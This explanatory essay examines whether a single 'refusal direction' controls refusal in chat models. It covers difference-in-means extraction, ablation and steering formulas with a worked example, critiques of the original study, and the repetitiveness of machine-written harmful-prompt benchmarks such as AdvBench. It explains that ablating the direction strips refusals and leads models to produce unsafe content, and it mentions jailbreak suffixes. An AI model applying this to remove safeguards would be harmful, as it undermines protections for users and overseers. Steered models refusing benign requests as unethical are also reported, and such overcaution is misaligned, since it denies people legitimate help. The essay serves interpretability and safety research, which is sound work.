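# Machine-written harmful prompts and the claim that a single direction controls refusal in language models

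## What is a refusal direction and how is one found?

Developers train chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. A refusal direction is a vector inside such a model that researchers can manipulate to make the model refuse less or more. They find it by comparing the model's internal activity on harmful instructions with its activity on benign ones. The current form of the method comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). The claim in that title can mean that such a direction exists (existence), that there is only one (uniqueness), that it represents refusal rather than something that accompanies refusal (meaning), or that it controls every kind of refusal (scope).

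Under any of these interpretations, the evidence depends on the prompts. Researchers compute the direction from a small set of instructions, and the harmful ones often come from compact machine-written collections such as AdvBench. If those instructions are very similar to one another, the direction might partly reflect that similarity. How much it could do so depends on what the method computes.

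### Activations and the residual stream

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a long list of numbers, its embedding. The list then passes through a stack of layers, 96 of them in the 2020 model GPT-3. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part transforms the list at each token separately. Neither part overwrites the list. Each computes an output and adds it on:

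new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any layer, it equals the token's embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. Layers pass information to one another through it, and it does no processing of its own. It holds hundreds of numbers per token in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding the opposite.

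An activation is the state of the residual stream at one layer and one token. It is a list of n numbers, so it can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space, or as an arrow from the origin to that point, and activations therefore have lengths and angles between them. The individual coordinates have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect a single coordinate to represent refusal. A direction is a better candidate, because a layer reads the residual stream by taking weighted sums of its coordinates, and a weighted sum measures how far an activation extends along some direction.

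The idea that models store concepts this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. Its best-known illustration comes from older word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", so adding one fixed vector turns either male word into its female counterpart. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form (all the features a network uses are directions) from a weak form (some are). The strong form has counterexamples, because some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, because any failed case can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to specify one model, one location in it, one feature and one set of inputs. They also separate whether a feature can be read from the activations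 from whether the model uses it to produce its output, two questions that researchers tend to conflate. A refusal direction must be one the model uses, and to show this researchers must intervene on the model as well as observe it.

### The difference in means

The usual recipe for a direction is short. Take a set of harmful prompts and a set of benign ones, together the extraction set. Run each prompt through the model and record the activation at one layer and one token position, normally among the formatting tokens that follow the user's instruction, where the model has already processed the whole request. Average the harmful activations, average the benign ones, and subtract:

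r = mean(harmful) − mean(benign)

The result, r, is the difference in means. Its length |r| is the distance between the two averages. Dividing r by |r| gives the unit vector r̂, which keeps only the direction.

Averaging helps because each activation encodes many features besides harm. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an activation as a point with a position along each of thousands of directions. Features that vary randomly within a set tend to average out, and subtracting one set's average from the other's removes features common to both. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) shows that in the ideal case, where every harmful activation differs from its benign partner by the same vector, the average of the differences is exactly that vector. A common alternative, taking the direction in which the differences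 vary most, may not recover it. In a 2023 post for the research group EleutherAI, Nora Belrose also argued that neutralising the difference-in-means direction is necessary and sufficient to erase all linearly readable information about a two-valued concept.

These arguments justify using the recipe to find whatever distinction separates the two sets, but they cannot guarantee that it is the intended one. If the harmful prompts are also shorter than the benign ones, or mostly open with the same few verbs, the formula includes that difference in r just as it includes harmfulness. The formula also contrasts harmful and benign requests without measuring refusal, so r is related to refusal only because the model tends to refuse the harmful requests and answer the benign ones.

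### Choosing one direction from many

Each combination of layer and token position yields its own r, so a model with 32 layers and five usable positions gives 160 candidates. Researchers test the candidates on validation prompts, a further small set of harmful and benign instructions, and pick one that changes refusal strongly and other behaviour little. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) presents both the difference in means and this selection step as standard background.

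Prompts are used twice, first to compute the averages and then to choose among the candidates. Refusal is first measured at the second step, which is why Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" as a name for what the vector does and leave open what it represents. The best of 160 scores will usually be somewhat too high, because it came first partly by luck with those particular prompts. A fair measurement therefore needs a third group of prompts, the test set, that played no part in either step. Even then, if all three groups come from similar collections, a candidate that works only on that style of request could pass every stage.

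### Ablation and steering

Given a direction, researchers intervene in two ways. Directional ablation removes from an activation x its component along r̂:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂·x)

The dot product r̂·x, found by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and summing the results, is how far the activation x extends along r̂. Subtracting that multiple of r̂ from x removes the component in that direction and leaves every perpendicular component unchanged. Researchers do this at every layer and every token because a later layer could otherwise add the component back.

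Steering adds a multiple of the vector:

x′ = x + αr

α sets the strength of steering. With α = 1, steering moves the benign average exactly onto the harmful average. Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, whereas the amount that ablation removes depends on the activation.

An example with two coordinates in place of several thousand shows the arithmetic. Suppose two harmful prompts produce the activations (10, 5) and (4, 9), and two benign prompts produce (3, 5) and (5, 1). The harmful mean is (7, 7) and the benign mean is (4, 3), so r = (3, 4). Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). To ablate the first harmful activation, compute r̂·x = 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10, then subtract 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8). The activation (10, 5) becomes (4, −3). As a check, 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × (−3) = 0. The same steps for all four points give:

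| Prompt | Activation | Component along r̂ | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | (10, 5) | 10.0 | (4, −3) |
| Harmful 2 | (4, 9) | 9.6 | (−1.76, 1.32) |
| Benign 1 | (3, 5) | 5.8 | (−0.48, 0.36) |
| Benign 2 | (5, 1) | 3.8 | (2.72, −2.04) |

After ablation, the harmful pair and the benign pair have the same mean, (1.12, −0.84). This always happens for the prompts used to compute the direction, because ablation removes the difference between their means. It isn't guaranteed for other prompts. If a third harmful prompt's activation differed from the benign ones in some other direction, part of that difference would remain.

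The table also shows that ablation sets every activation's component along r̂ to zero, well below the benign activations' original average of 4.8. In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) object that this assumes a behaviour is naturally absent at zero, when typical activations often lie far from the origin. They instead set the component to the benign average, which in the example would turn (10, 5) into (6.88, 0.84) rather than (4, −3).

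Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. If the two harmful prompts had averaged (8, 6), r would have been (4, 3), and its cosine similarity with the original (3, 4) would be 24/25, or 0.96. Even with a similarity this high, ablating the original direction from (4, 3) leaves a remainder of length 1.4, which is 28% of the vector's length. As Lee and colleagues note, even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in spaces with thousands of dimensions. With 4,096 coordinates, the typical cosine between two random directions is about 0.016 in size, so a value of 0.3 is far more agreement than chance would produce, even though the angle is wide. But exceeding chance is weak evidence that two directions are related,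 because real activations do not spread evenly in all directions.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablation tests whether the model needs the direction to refuse. Researchers remove the component along that direction while the model processes harmful prompts it normally refuses, and check whether it stops refusing. Steering tests whether the direction is enough to cause refusal. Researchers add the vector while the model processes benign prompts it normally answers, and check whether it starts refusing. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, call these the necessity test and the sufficiency test. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, expect a direction that reliably controls a behaviour to pass both, and note that many steering studies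 report mainly the sufficiency test.

Neither result implies the other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain why with two small circuits in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to experiments that swap internal activations between runs. Their reasoning also applies to refusal. A model might refuse only when two signals are both present, one for "this is dangerous" and one for "the user wants help doing it". Ablating either signal stops the refusal, so each is necessary, but adding only one to a harmless request doesn't cause a refusal, so neither is sufficient. Another model might refuse when it detects either violence or fraud. Adding either signal triggers a refusal, so each is sufficient, but neither is necessary, because the model still refuses a request that involves both after one signal is ablated. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*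 (2026) proves a version of the second case for an idealised network, where redundancy lets a single component flip a decision even though removing any one component changes nothing.

Each test can also mislead. Ablation may push activations to values they seldom take, and if the model stops refusing because its output has become incoherent, that shows little about refusal. Researchers therefore have to check that the answers still make sense. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a steering vector may mix several concepts, or may work through a mechanism the model does not ordinarily use. They also use "necessary" more strictly than most, for a claim about what would have happened on a particular input with everything else held fixed. An average effect over a batch of prompts does not establish such a claim. That seems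 logically right, so a successful ablation is better described as evidence of necessity than as proof. Passing both tests does not show that a direction is unique either, since other directions might pass them too.

The results of both tests depend on the prompts used. Heimersheim and Nanda write that the results of any activation swapping experiment apply only to the prompts tested. For the model that refuses violence or fraud, if every harmful prompt in the test set concerns violence, ablating the violence signal will end all the refusals, and the signal will look necessary for refusal in general. Adding one fraudulent request would expose the mistake, because the model would still refuse it.

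## What did the original single-direction study test?

Arditi and colleagues first tried to find the circuit for refusal, the particular attention heads and neurons that together make a chat model decline a request. They traced its rough outline but learned little from it, so they moved to a more abstract hypothesis: many different harmful requests all activate one intermediate feature, which makes the model refuse. They set this out in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a preview posted in April 2024, two months before the paper. If the hypothesis is right, removing the feature should stop refusals and inserting it should cause them.

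The team expected that inserting the direction would cause refusals, and called this result unsurprising in its preview. In 2023, Zou and colleagues had added a harmfulness direction to the chat model Vicuna 13B and raised its refusals of harmless prompts by eight percentage points. Stopping refusals had proved harder. Rimsky and colleagues had steered a model against a refusal direction taken from multiple-choice answers, which changed its multiple-choice answers but did not stop it from refusing in ordinary prose. The team credited both earlier results and presented as new its finding that ablation stopped refusals.

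### The prompts

The paper used separate prompts for computing the averages, choosing a direction and testing it:

| Purpose | Harmful prompts | Benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Computing the averages | 128 | 128 from Alpaca |
| Choosing among the candidates | 32 | 32 from Alpaca |
| Testing ablation and steering | 100 from JailbreakBench | 100 from Alpaca |

The team sampled the 160 harmful prompts in the top two rows from four collections: AdvBench, a set of prompts written by a language model; MaliciousInstruct, a smaller set of similar requests; TDC2023, from the Trojan Detection Challenge competition; and HarmBench, a benchmark for jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety training). Alpaca is a large collection of everyday instructions.

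Arditi and colleagues filtered these prompts so that none overlapped with the test prompts. This prevents the simplest kind of leak, in which the same request helps both to determine the direction and to confirm it. But the two sets still share sources. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) took 18 of the 100 harmful prompts in *JailbreakBench* from AdvBench and 27 from TDC2023 and HarmBench, and wrote the other 55 themselves. So 45 of the test prompts come from collections that also supplied the extraction set. If a collection has a characteristic style, that style appears in both the extraction prompts and the test prompts.

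Shared sources cannot account for a nearly complete loss of refusals, because 55 of the 100 prompts were new. Suppose a model refuses all 100 prompts before ablation and 10 afterwards. Even if all ten remaining refusals were on new prompts, ablation would have worked on 45 of the 55. Shared sources could still make the loss look somewhat more complete than it is, and scoring the 45 and the 55 separately would show by how much. New prompts can also resemble old ones, though, and we can infer little about a prompt's wording from its source.

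I think the benign side of the comparison is weaker, as it would be in any contrast with Alpaca, because Alpaca's instructions differ from the harmful ones in subject and vocabulary as well as in harmfulness. Chao and colleagues also wrote a benign prompt on the same topic as each harmful one, and using such prompts for the contrast would have removed much of the difference in subject.

The team also filtered the prompts by estimating how likely the model was to refuse each one. They dropped harmful prompts it was likely to answer and benign prompts it was likely to refuse. This ties the direction more closely to refusal, because the harmful average now comes from requests the model declines. But it also makes harmfulness and refusal coincide almost perfectly in the remaining prompts, so the difference in means cannot separate the two.

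### How the team chose the direction

The team scored each candidate direction on the 32 harmful and 32 benign validation prompts. To do this quickly, they measured the probability that the model's first word would be a typical opening for a refusal, instead of generating whole answers. They then picked the candidate whose ablation reduced refusal most, subject to three conditions. Adding the candidate had to make the model refuse benign prompts, ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on benign prompts nearly unchanged, and it could not come from the last layers. A direction from those layers may do little more than make one particular word more likely, so removing it might stop the model from opening with "I" without affecting whatever led it to refuse.

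These conditions make the result more interesting because they exclude directions that work by damaging the model or blocking a stock phrase. But they also mean the chosen direction had already passed a small version of both tests before the team ran the real ones. The earlier preview of the experiment is in one respect better evidence for steering. There, the team chose the direction only for its ability to stop refusals, not to cause them, and adding it still caused refusals.

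### What happened on the test prompts

Arditi and colleagues ran the procedure on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They computed a separate direction for each model because the coordinates of one model's residual stream don't correspond to those of another's.

They gave each response two scores. The refusal score is 1 if the response contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and 0 otherwise. The safety score is 1 if Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to classify harmful content, rates the response safe, and 0 if it rates it unsafe. Phrase matching is a crude measure. When Chao and colleagues compared ways of deciding whether a jailbreak had succeeded, phrase matching agreed with the majority of three human experts on 56% of 300 responses, while Llama Guard 2 agreed on 87.7%.

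Using both scores helps distinguish outcomes that would look the same on one score alone. An ordinary refusal gets 1 on both, and a harmful answer gets 0 on both. If ablation had merely broken the model, so that it kept repeating one word, the refusal score would be 0 but the safety score would still be 1.

Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of the 100 harmful prompts. With the direction ablated, they refused few of them, and Llama Guard 2 rated far more of their responses as unsafe. The models were therefore producing content they normally withhold, so incoherent output cannot be the main reason refusals fell. The paper also reports that ablation had little effect on other capabilities.

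In the steering test, the researchers added the vector at the layer it came from while the models processed the 100 benign prompts. Models that normally answer such requests began to refuse them. The preview gives two examples from Gemma 7B. The steered model replied to a request for five books about machine learning by saying that listing them would be unethical and potentially harmful. When asked why gamification matters in education, it answered that gamification can be harmful and addictive.

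By the previous section's standard, the direction passed the tests of necessity and sufficiency, at least on average and for these prompts. The result held in 13 models, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one developer's training. But the study drew its prompts from the same collections for every model, so if something about AdvBench or Alpaca affects the result, it could affect all 13 in the same way.

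### Does the plot of activations show one dimension?

In the preview, the team also applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data varies most, to the harmful and benign activations together. The first component alone separated the two groups, and after a certain layer it matched the difference in means. The team took this as strong evidence that the model represents refusal in one dimension.

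It is weaker than that. When the two sets are the same size, the variance of the pooled activations along any unit vector u is

variance along u = average variance within the two sets + (r·u)²/4

The last term is largest when u points along r, where it equals |r|²/4. If the two averages are far apart compared with the spread inside each set, the first component will point almost exactly along r, regardless of how the model uses the information. Two sets of near-copies would easily produce this result because each has hardly any internal spread. If all the harmful prompts were identical to one another, and all the benign prompts were too, all the variance would lie along r.

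The plot therefore shows that one contrast dominates these activations. It cannot show how many dimensions refusal has, because it doesn't compare different kinds of refusal. The ablation result is much stronger evidence, because the team changed the model and saw its behaviour change.

### Existence

The experiments are good evidence that a refusal direction exists. In every model, the team found a direction whose removal stopped most refusals and whose addition caused them. They describe the paper as an "existence proof" and leave the best way of extracting such a direction to later work. *Experiments on Refusal Shape in LLMs* repeated the steps on Llama-2 7B, one of the original 13 models, and again found a direction that worked. It then tested several kinds of harmful request, because the researchers did not think that finding one such direction was enough to show it was the only one.

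Repetitive extraction prompts do little to weaken this reading. They might yield an impure direction, but if ablating that direction stops refusals on separate prompts, then a direction with that effect exists. The test could still be flawed if its prompts are too similar to represent harmful requests in general.

### Uniqueness

Other directions might also have passed the original study's tests, but the selection step kept only the best candidate. Readers easily misread "a single direction" in the study's title as "the only direction". *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for example, credits Arditi and colleagues with showing that refusal is mediated by "the single direction".

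A feature mediates refusal if harmful requests cause refusals through that feature. Ablation is good evidence of this, but the word "mediated" can mislead because several features can mediate the same behaviour in sequence. For example, a feature that represents danger might activate a second feature that represents the need to decline, which then causes the refusal. Removing either feature would stop the refusal, and adding either could cause one. A researcher who found either feature would therefore see the same results that Arditi and colleagues saw.

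The team had also half expected refusal to be one-dimensional. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, later wrote in a comment on the preview that he had thought it standard wisdom that most concepts correspond to a single direction. He had not considered the paper a big deal, but it was later cited more than 400 times.

Other work gives reasons to doubt that a single direction controls refusal. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, for five traits in two models, many vectors pointing in different directions changed behaviour in the same way. Researchers have also found families of directions, called concept cones, that control refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes them as a challenge to the single-direction assumption.

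### Meaning

Arditi and colleagues write in the preview that "these directions may actually represent other concepts", such as harm, danger or something uninterpretable.

The study's design could not distinguish refusal from harmfulness, because the harmful prompts in the extraction set were also the ones the model refused. Sorting prompts by the model's response doesn't necessarily solve this. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* contrasts refused with answered prompts from a collection called BeaverTails, but if a model refuses mainly harmful prompts, this produces almost the same two groups. Separating the two concepts requires harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses.

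Gemma 7B's replies about machine learning books and gamification suggest that the vector partly represents harm, because the model called these harmless subjects unethical or dangerous instead of declining without a reason. But these are two selected examples, and a model trained to justify its refusals on moral grounds might give the same replies even if the vector represented only the decision to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports causal evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and that a model can refuse an instruction it internally treats as harmless.

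In any case, a behavioural test cannot show which concept a given vector represents if many vectors can produce the same output, as the work on non-identifiability found.

### Scope

The original hypothesis concerned "a wide range of harmful prompts", which is narrower than refusal in general. The test prompts match it fairly well. JailbreakBench covers ten categories of misuse, including fraud, malware, harassment, physical harm, privacy and disinformation, and Chao and colleagues took care to avoid duplicate requests. However, ablation can work poorly in one category without lowering the average over 100 prompts very much. With about ten prompts per category, a model could refuse every request in one category and still answer 90% of the total.

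Chat models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when they lack a capability like access to live information or when the request is too vague to answer. The 2024 experiments did not test whether ablation affects these refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories and found that the directions differed. Those for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals over missing capabilities or unclear requests.

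In the Llama 2 models, removing the direction had far less effect when the input included the default system prompt, a standing set of instructions placed before the user's message. In the preview, the team was unsure whether the result would hold as open models grew larger and developers trained them in other ways.

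## How were the harmful prompts written, and how repetitive are they?

AdvBench is the best known of the four collections from which Arditi and colleagues drew their harmful prompts. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) built it for *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* to test an automatic jailbreak, not to study a model's internal activity. The jailbreak adds a string of text to the end of a harmful request. They wanted one string that would work on many requests, so they needed several hundred that chat models reliably refuse, which AdvBench provided. Without the jailbreak, Claude and PaLM-2 complied with none of 388 test requests, GPT-3.5 with 1.8% and GPT-4 with 8%.

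Variety mattered less for testing whether the jailbreak works, because a request that closely resembles an earlier one can still show this. However, a success rate that includes many near-repeats is based on fewer distinct cases than it appears to be.

### How a language model wrote AdvBench

The team wrote 50 harmful instructions by hand. It then repeatedly picked five of the 50 at random, showed them to a language model as examples, and asked for ten more. The model was Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, a variant of the open chat model Vicuna that will write material most chat models refuse to write. Zou and colleagues describe a set of 500 instructions, while later researchers count 520. At ten per round, 520 instructions would take 52 rounds, and each handwritten example would appear in about five of them.

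A model that sees five examples tends to copy their form as well as their subject. If all five are one-sentence commands, it will probably write ten more one-sentence commands. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), which presents a benchmark of 440 unsafe requests, notes that every prompt in AdvBench is an imperative. People often phrase requests to chatbots as questions, and changing a command into a question can change whether a model refuses.

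The model also has no memory of earlier rounds. In round 40 it has no record of what it wrote in round 3, so it can easily produce the same request again. Suppose it picked each of the 520 instructions at random from a stock of 500 equally likely requests. The expected number of different requests would be

500 × (1 − (499/500)⁵²⁰) ≈ 323

Nearly 200 of the 520 would then be repeats. Real language models give some requests a much higher probability than others, which makes repeats even more common. The ten instructions within a round should repeat one another less, because the model generates each one with the earlier ones in its context. A filter could have removed the repeats afterwards, but Zou and colleagues do not describe one.

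In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue that machine-written collections tend to be repetitive and often contain requests that are badly posed, impossible to answer or not really forbidden. They counted 24 AdvBench prompts that ask for bomb-making instructions, about 5% of the collection. They also criticise a prompt about eco-terrorism because its wording implies that eco-terrorists aim to damage the environment. They found faults in human-written collections too, including a request for classified information that no model should have.

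### How similar are the prompts?

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, measured repetition across all 520 AdvBench prompts. They converted each prompt into a vector with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that gives sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. They then computed the cosine similarity of all 134,940 pairs of prompts. At a given threshold, they called a prompt duplicated if its similarity to at least one other prompt reached the threshold, and unique otherwise.

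At a similarity threshold of 0.99, over 11% of AdvBench prompts were duplicates, which the researchers describe as almost exact copies. At 0.95, over 45% were duplicates, or more than 234 prompts. At 0.85, only about 11% of the prompts were unique.

There is no agreed similarity threshold above which two prompts count as duplicates, so these percentages need a comparison. Golchin and Wetter took a random sample of the same size from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They matched the sizes because a prompt in a larger collection has more chances to resemble another. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, nearly 94% of the mathematics problems were unique.

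They consider this a lenient comparison, since nobody expects school mathematics problems to be especially varied. But it is harsh in one respect, because a typical problem is a short story with its own names, objects and numbers, while an AdvBench prompt is one sentence. Two prompts that share a verb and an object therefore have little room to differ.

HarmBench offers a fairer comparison, because its 200 standard prompts are also self-contained harmful requests. At the 0.85 threshold, 16% of them were duplicated, compared with about 89% in AdvBench and 3.5% in a mathematics sample the same size as HarmBench. HarmBench's smaller size explains part of the gap with AdvBench, but not most of it. If every pair of prompts had the same independent chance of matching, expanding HarmBench to AdvBench's 520 prompts would raise its share to about 37%. Most of AdvBench's repetition therefore probably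 comes from how its makers generated it, and not simply from its prompts being short and harmful.

For their later experiments, Golchin and Wetter grouped prompts with a similarity above 0.9 and kept one from each group. This left 207 of the 520 AdvBench prompts and all 200 from HarmBench. If they applied the same rule to both datasets, no two HarmBench prompts had a similarity above 0.9, while almost half of the AdvBench prompts had a match at 0.95.

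### What the percentages leave open

The same share of duplicated prompts can come from many small groups or a few large ones. Suppose 234 AdvBench prompts have a match at 0.95. Keeping one prompt from each group would leave 403 prompts in the collection if the 234 form 117 separate pairs, but only 287 if they form a single block of near-copies.

The difference grows when researchers use only a sample. Arditi and colleagues averaged 128 prompts. If researchers draw that many at random from the 520, both members of a given pair are included only about 6% of the time, so about seven of the 117 pairs would stay intact, giving 14 prompts with a near-copy. A block of 234 would contribute about 58 prompts, all near-copies of one another. Sampling thus breaks up most small groups but leaves a large group's share of the average about the same, and that share affects how strongly the group can influence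 an extracted direction. Golchin and Wetter warn that a subset of such a collection can contain many prompts from the same group.

The real groups must lie between these extremes. With 207 prompts left at the 0.9 threshold, the groups average 2.5 prompts, counting a prompt without a match as a group of one. That average could come from many small groups or a few large ones. The 24 requests for bomb-making instructions suggest that at least one group is large, though some of them may differ enough in wording to fall below the threshold.

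Group sizes also depend on how researchers treat chains of matches. If prompts A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and so do B and C, the similarity between A and C can be as low as 0.62. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, and two such angles can add up to about 52 degrees. Grouping all three prompts therefore treats A and C as duplicates even though they may not be very similar.

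A high similarity score can come from shared wording, shared meaning or both. Two prompts might ask for tutorials on different crimes in nearly the same words, or ask about the same crime in different words. Golchin and Wetter report that pairs scoring above 0.9 have similar sentence structures and the same harmful intent, but the score alone doesn't show how much each contributes. They chose their embedding model partly out of concern that shared openings can make all the prompts look alike and the scores uninformative. A different embedding model would give different percentages, so the contrasts with HarmBench and GSM8K are more reliable than any single figure for AdvBench.

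The scores also measure similarity between sentence embeddings, not between activations in the chat models that researchers study. Two prompts with a similarity of 0.95 in all-MiniLM-L6-v2 might be closer together or further apart in the residual stream of Llama 2 or Gemma, at the layer and token where researchers compute a refusal direction. Anyone with access to a chat model's activations could measure this with the same pairwise comparison.

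### Triggering cues

AdvBench prompts also share a vocabulary. Golchin and Wetter combined AdvBench with HarmBench and found the 40 most common single words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases. Many were what they call triggering cues, words or phrases with an overtly negative or sensitive sense. Some cues, such as "steal", are negative in themselves, while others become negative only in a harmful request. The words in "without getting caught" are individually neutral but together signal that the user wants to evade detection. Golchin and Wetter also count "step-by-step instructions" as a cue in harmful requests, though the phrase would be harmless in a request for a recipe.

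The common words tend to recur inside the common phrases. "Steal", for example, appears in several frequent phrases about sensitive, confidential or personal information. This repetition produces near-duplicate prompts, because two short commands that share an opening verb and a three-word phrase have much of their text in common.

This evidence is less precise than the similarity scores. AdvBench supplies 520 of the 720 prompts in the combined collection, so the lists mostly describe AdvBench. The researchers chose the cue phrases using their own judgement and do not report what share of prompts contain one. They also removed common instruction words such as "write", "create" and "develop" before counting, which makes the harmful vocabulary easier to see but hides how often the prompts begin the same way.

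Golchin and Wetter object to the cues mainly because they are unrealistic. They argue that people with harmful aims usually disguise them and seldom describe their own requests as crimes. Some lack of realism is acceptable in a study of refusal directions, because a model that refuses a blatant request is still refusing. A more serious problem is that everyday instructions rarely contain such cues, so the difference in means will reflect the cues as well as the harm.

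A harmful request usually has to mention the harm somehow, so it wouldn't make sense to remove every cue from the harmful prompts. Researchers can instead use similar words in the benign prompts. Chao and colleagues wrote JailbreakBench's benign prompts partly to catch models that refuse whenever a prompt contains a keyword associated with harm. XSTest, a human-written collection in Xie and colleagues' survey of safety datasets, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, for example because they use a word with both a violent and an innocent meaning.

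### Who wrote the other collections?

A study that combines several collections gains less variety than their number suggests, because some of them have a common origin.

A language model also wrote MaliciousInstruct. According to Xie and colleagues, a jailbroken ChatGPT generated its 100 prompts, which cover ten subjects such as theft, defamation and tax fraud. Souly and colleagues object that some of these requests are not really forbidden. One asks about cannabis edibles, which are legal in many places, and GPT-4 readily answers it. Arditi and colleagues would probably have excluded a prompt like this, because they dropped harmful prompts that the model they were studying was likely to answer.

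For *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) first had GPT-4 combine the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into one summary. Several of them used this summary as a guide to write harmful requests by hand, then removed or changed those that many people might make for legitimate reasons. The full benchmark has 510 requests: the 200 standard ones, 100 that ask for copyrighted text, 100 that come with a passage of background information and 110 that include an image.

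Mazeika and colleagues modelled HarmBench's standard requests on AdvBench and TDC2023, and two members of the team, Andy Zou and Zifan Wang, had also helped create AdvBench. Yet Golchin and Wetter found far less repetition in HarmBench than in AdvBench. Writing the requests by hand seems to have avoided most of the near-copies, though they may still share AdvBench's short, direct and self-contained style.

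HarmBench's requests with background information differ even more from that style. The team wanted many of HarmBench's requests to be for help that a search engine could not provide. To check this, one author searched Google for answers to 20 random requests from each of three collections. The searches succeeded for 50% of the AdvBench requests, 55% of the MaliciousInstruct requests, and none of the HarmBench requests with background information. The test was small and measured how easy answers were to find, not how similar the requests were. But a request that a quick search can answer is probably general, with few details to distinguish it from others.

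The origin of the TDC2023 prompts is less well documented. They come from the red-teaming track of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, in which contestants tried to make models misbehave. According to Chao and colleagues, HarmBench later incorporated them, so a study that uses both datasets may be using the same source twice.

Alpaca, the usual source of benign prompts, is also machine-written. Stanford researchers had an OpenAI model generate about 52,000 everyday instructions from a small set of human-written examples. The typical contrast between AdvBench and Alpaca therefore compares the outputs of two different models prompted with different examples. Subtracting the averages would largely cancel a general machine-written style, but not the patterns specific to each collection.

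Like JailbreakBench, the newer benchmarks StrongREJECT and SORRY-Bench draw on AdvBench. Souly and colleagues took 25 of StrongREJECT's 313 prompts from AdvBench, wrote or generated 221 themselves, and took the rest from other earlier sources. Xie and colleagues began SORRY-Bench with prompts from ten earlier collections, including AdvBench, but changed or replaced most of them. Only 26 of its 440 prompts are identical to prompts in those collections.

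| Collection | Who or what wrote the harmful prompts | Connection to AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | An uncensored Vicuna model, from 50 human-written examples | |
| MaliciousInstruct | A jailbroken ChatGPT | None reported |
| TDC2023 | Poorly documented | Also a model for HarmBench |
| HarmBench | Its authors, by hand | Standard prompts modelled on AdvBench |
| JailbreakBench | Its authors (55 of 100) and earlier collections | 18 prompts |
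| StrongREJECT | Its authors, two language models and earlier collections | 25 prompts |
| SORRY-Bench | Its authors and earlier collections | One of ten starting points |

StrongREJECT kept only 25 of AdvBench's prompts, but that number doesn't show how many are distinct, because repetition was only one reason for removal. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI embeddings to remove near-duplicates, but they also excluded whole categories that models usually answer, any prompt that at least one of nine test models failed to reject, and vague or unanswerable requests. The same process kept 12 of MaliciousInstruct's 100 prompts, or 12%, against about 5% of AdvBench's. The 25 AdvBench prompts would also be 12% of the 207 that Golchin and Wetter kept. Repetition could therefore explain why StrongREJECT kept a smaller share of AdvBench, although the two teams used different embeddings and this agreement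 may be a coincidence.

### Criticism and continued use

In 2024, three groups that built newer benchmarks criticised the existing collections. Souly and colleagues complained about machine-written prompts. Chao and colleagues wrote that many datasets contained duplicates or requests that no model could fulfil. Xie and colleagues sorted prompts from ten collections into 44 categories and objected to the imbalance between subjects, having found many prompts about fraud and hacking and far fewer about self-harm or crimes involving animals.

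Golchin and Wetter did not analyse the balance of subjects, because they think most datasets cover a good range. The two assessments are compatible, since a collection can cover many subjects and still devote most of its prompts to a few. In the basic version of SORRY-Bench, Xie and colleagues gave each of 44 categories ten prompts. They deliberately wrote every prompt as a command, the usual form in AdvBench. They then made 20 altered versions of each, including questions, slang, misspellings and translations, for a further 8,800 prompts. The models they tested complied at markedly different rates across these versions, so wording affects refusal even when the request stays the same.

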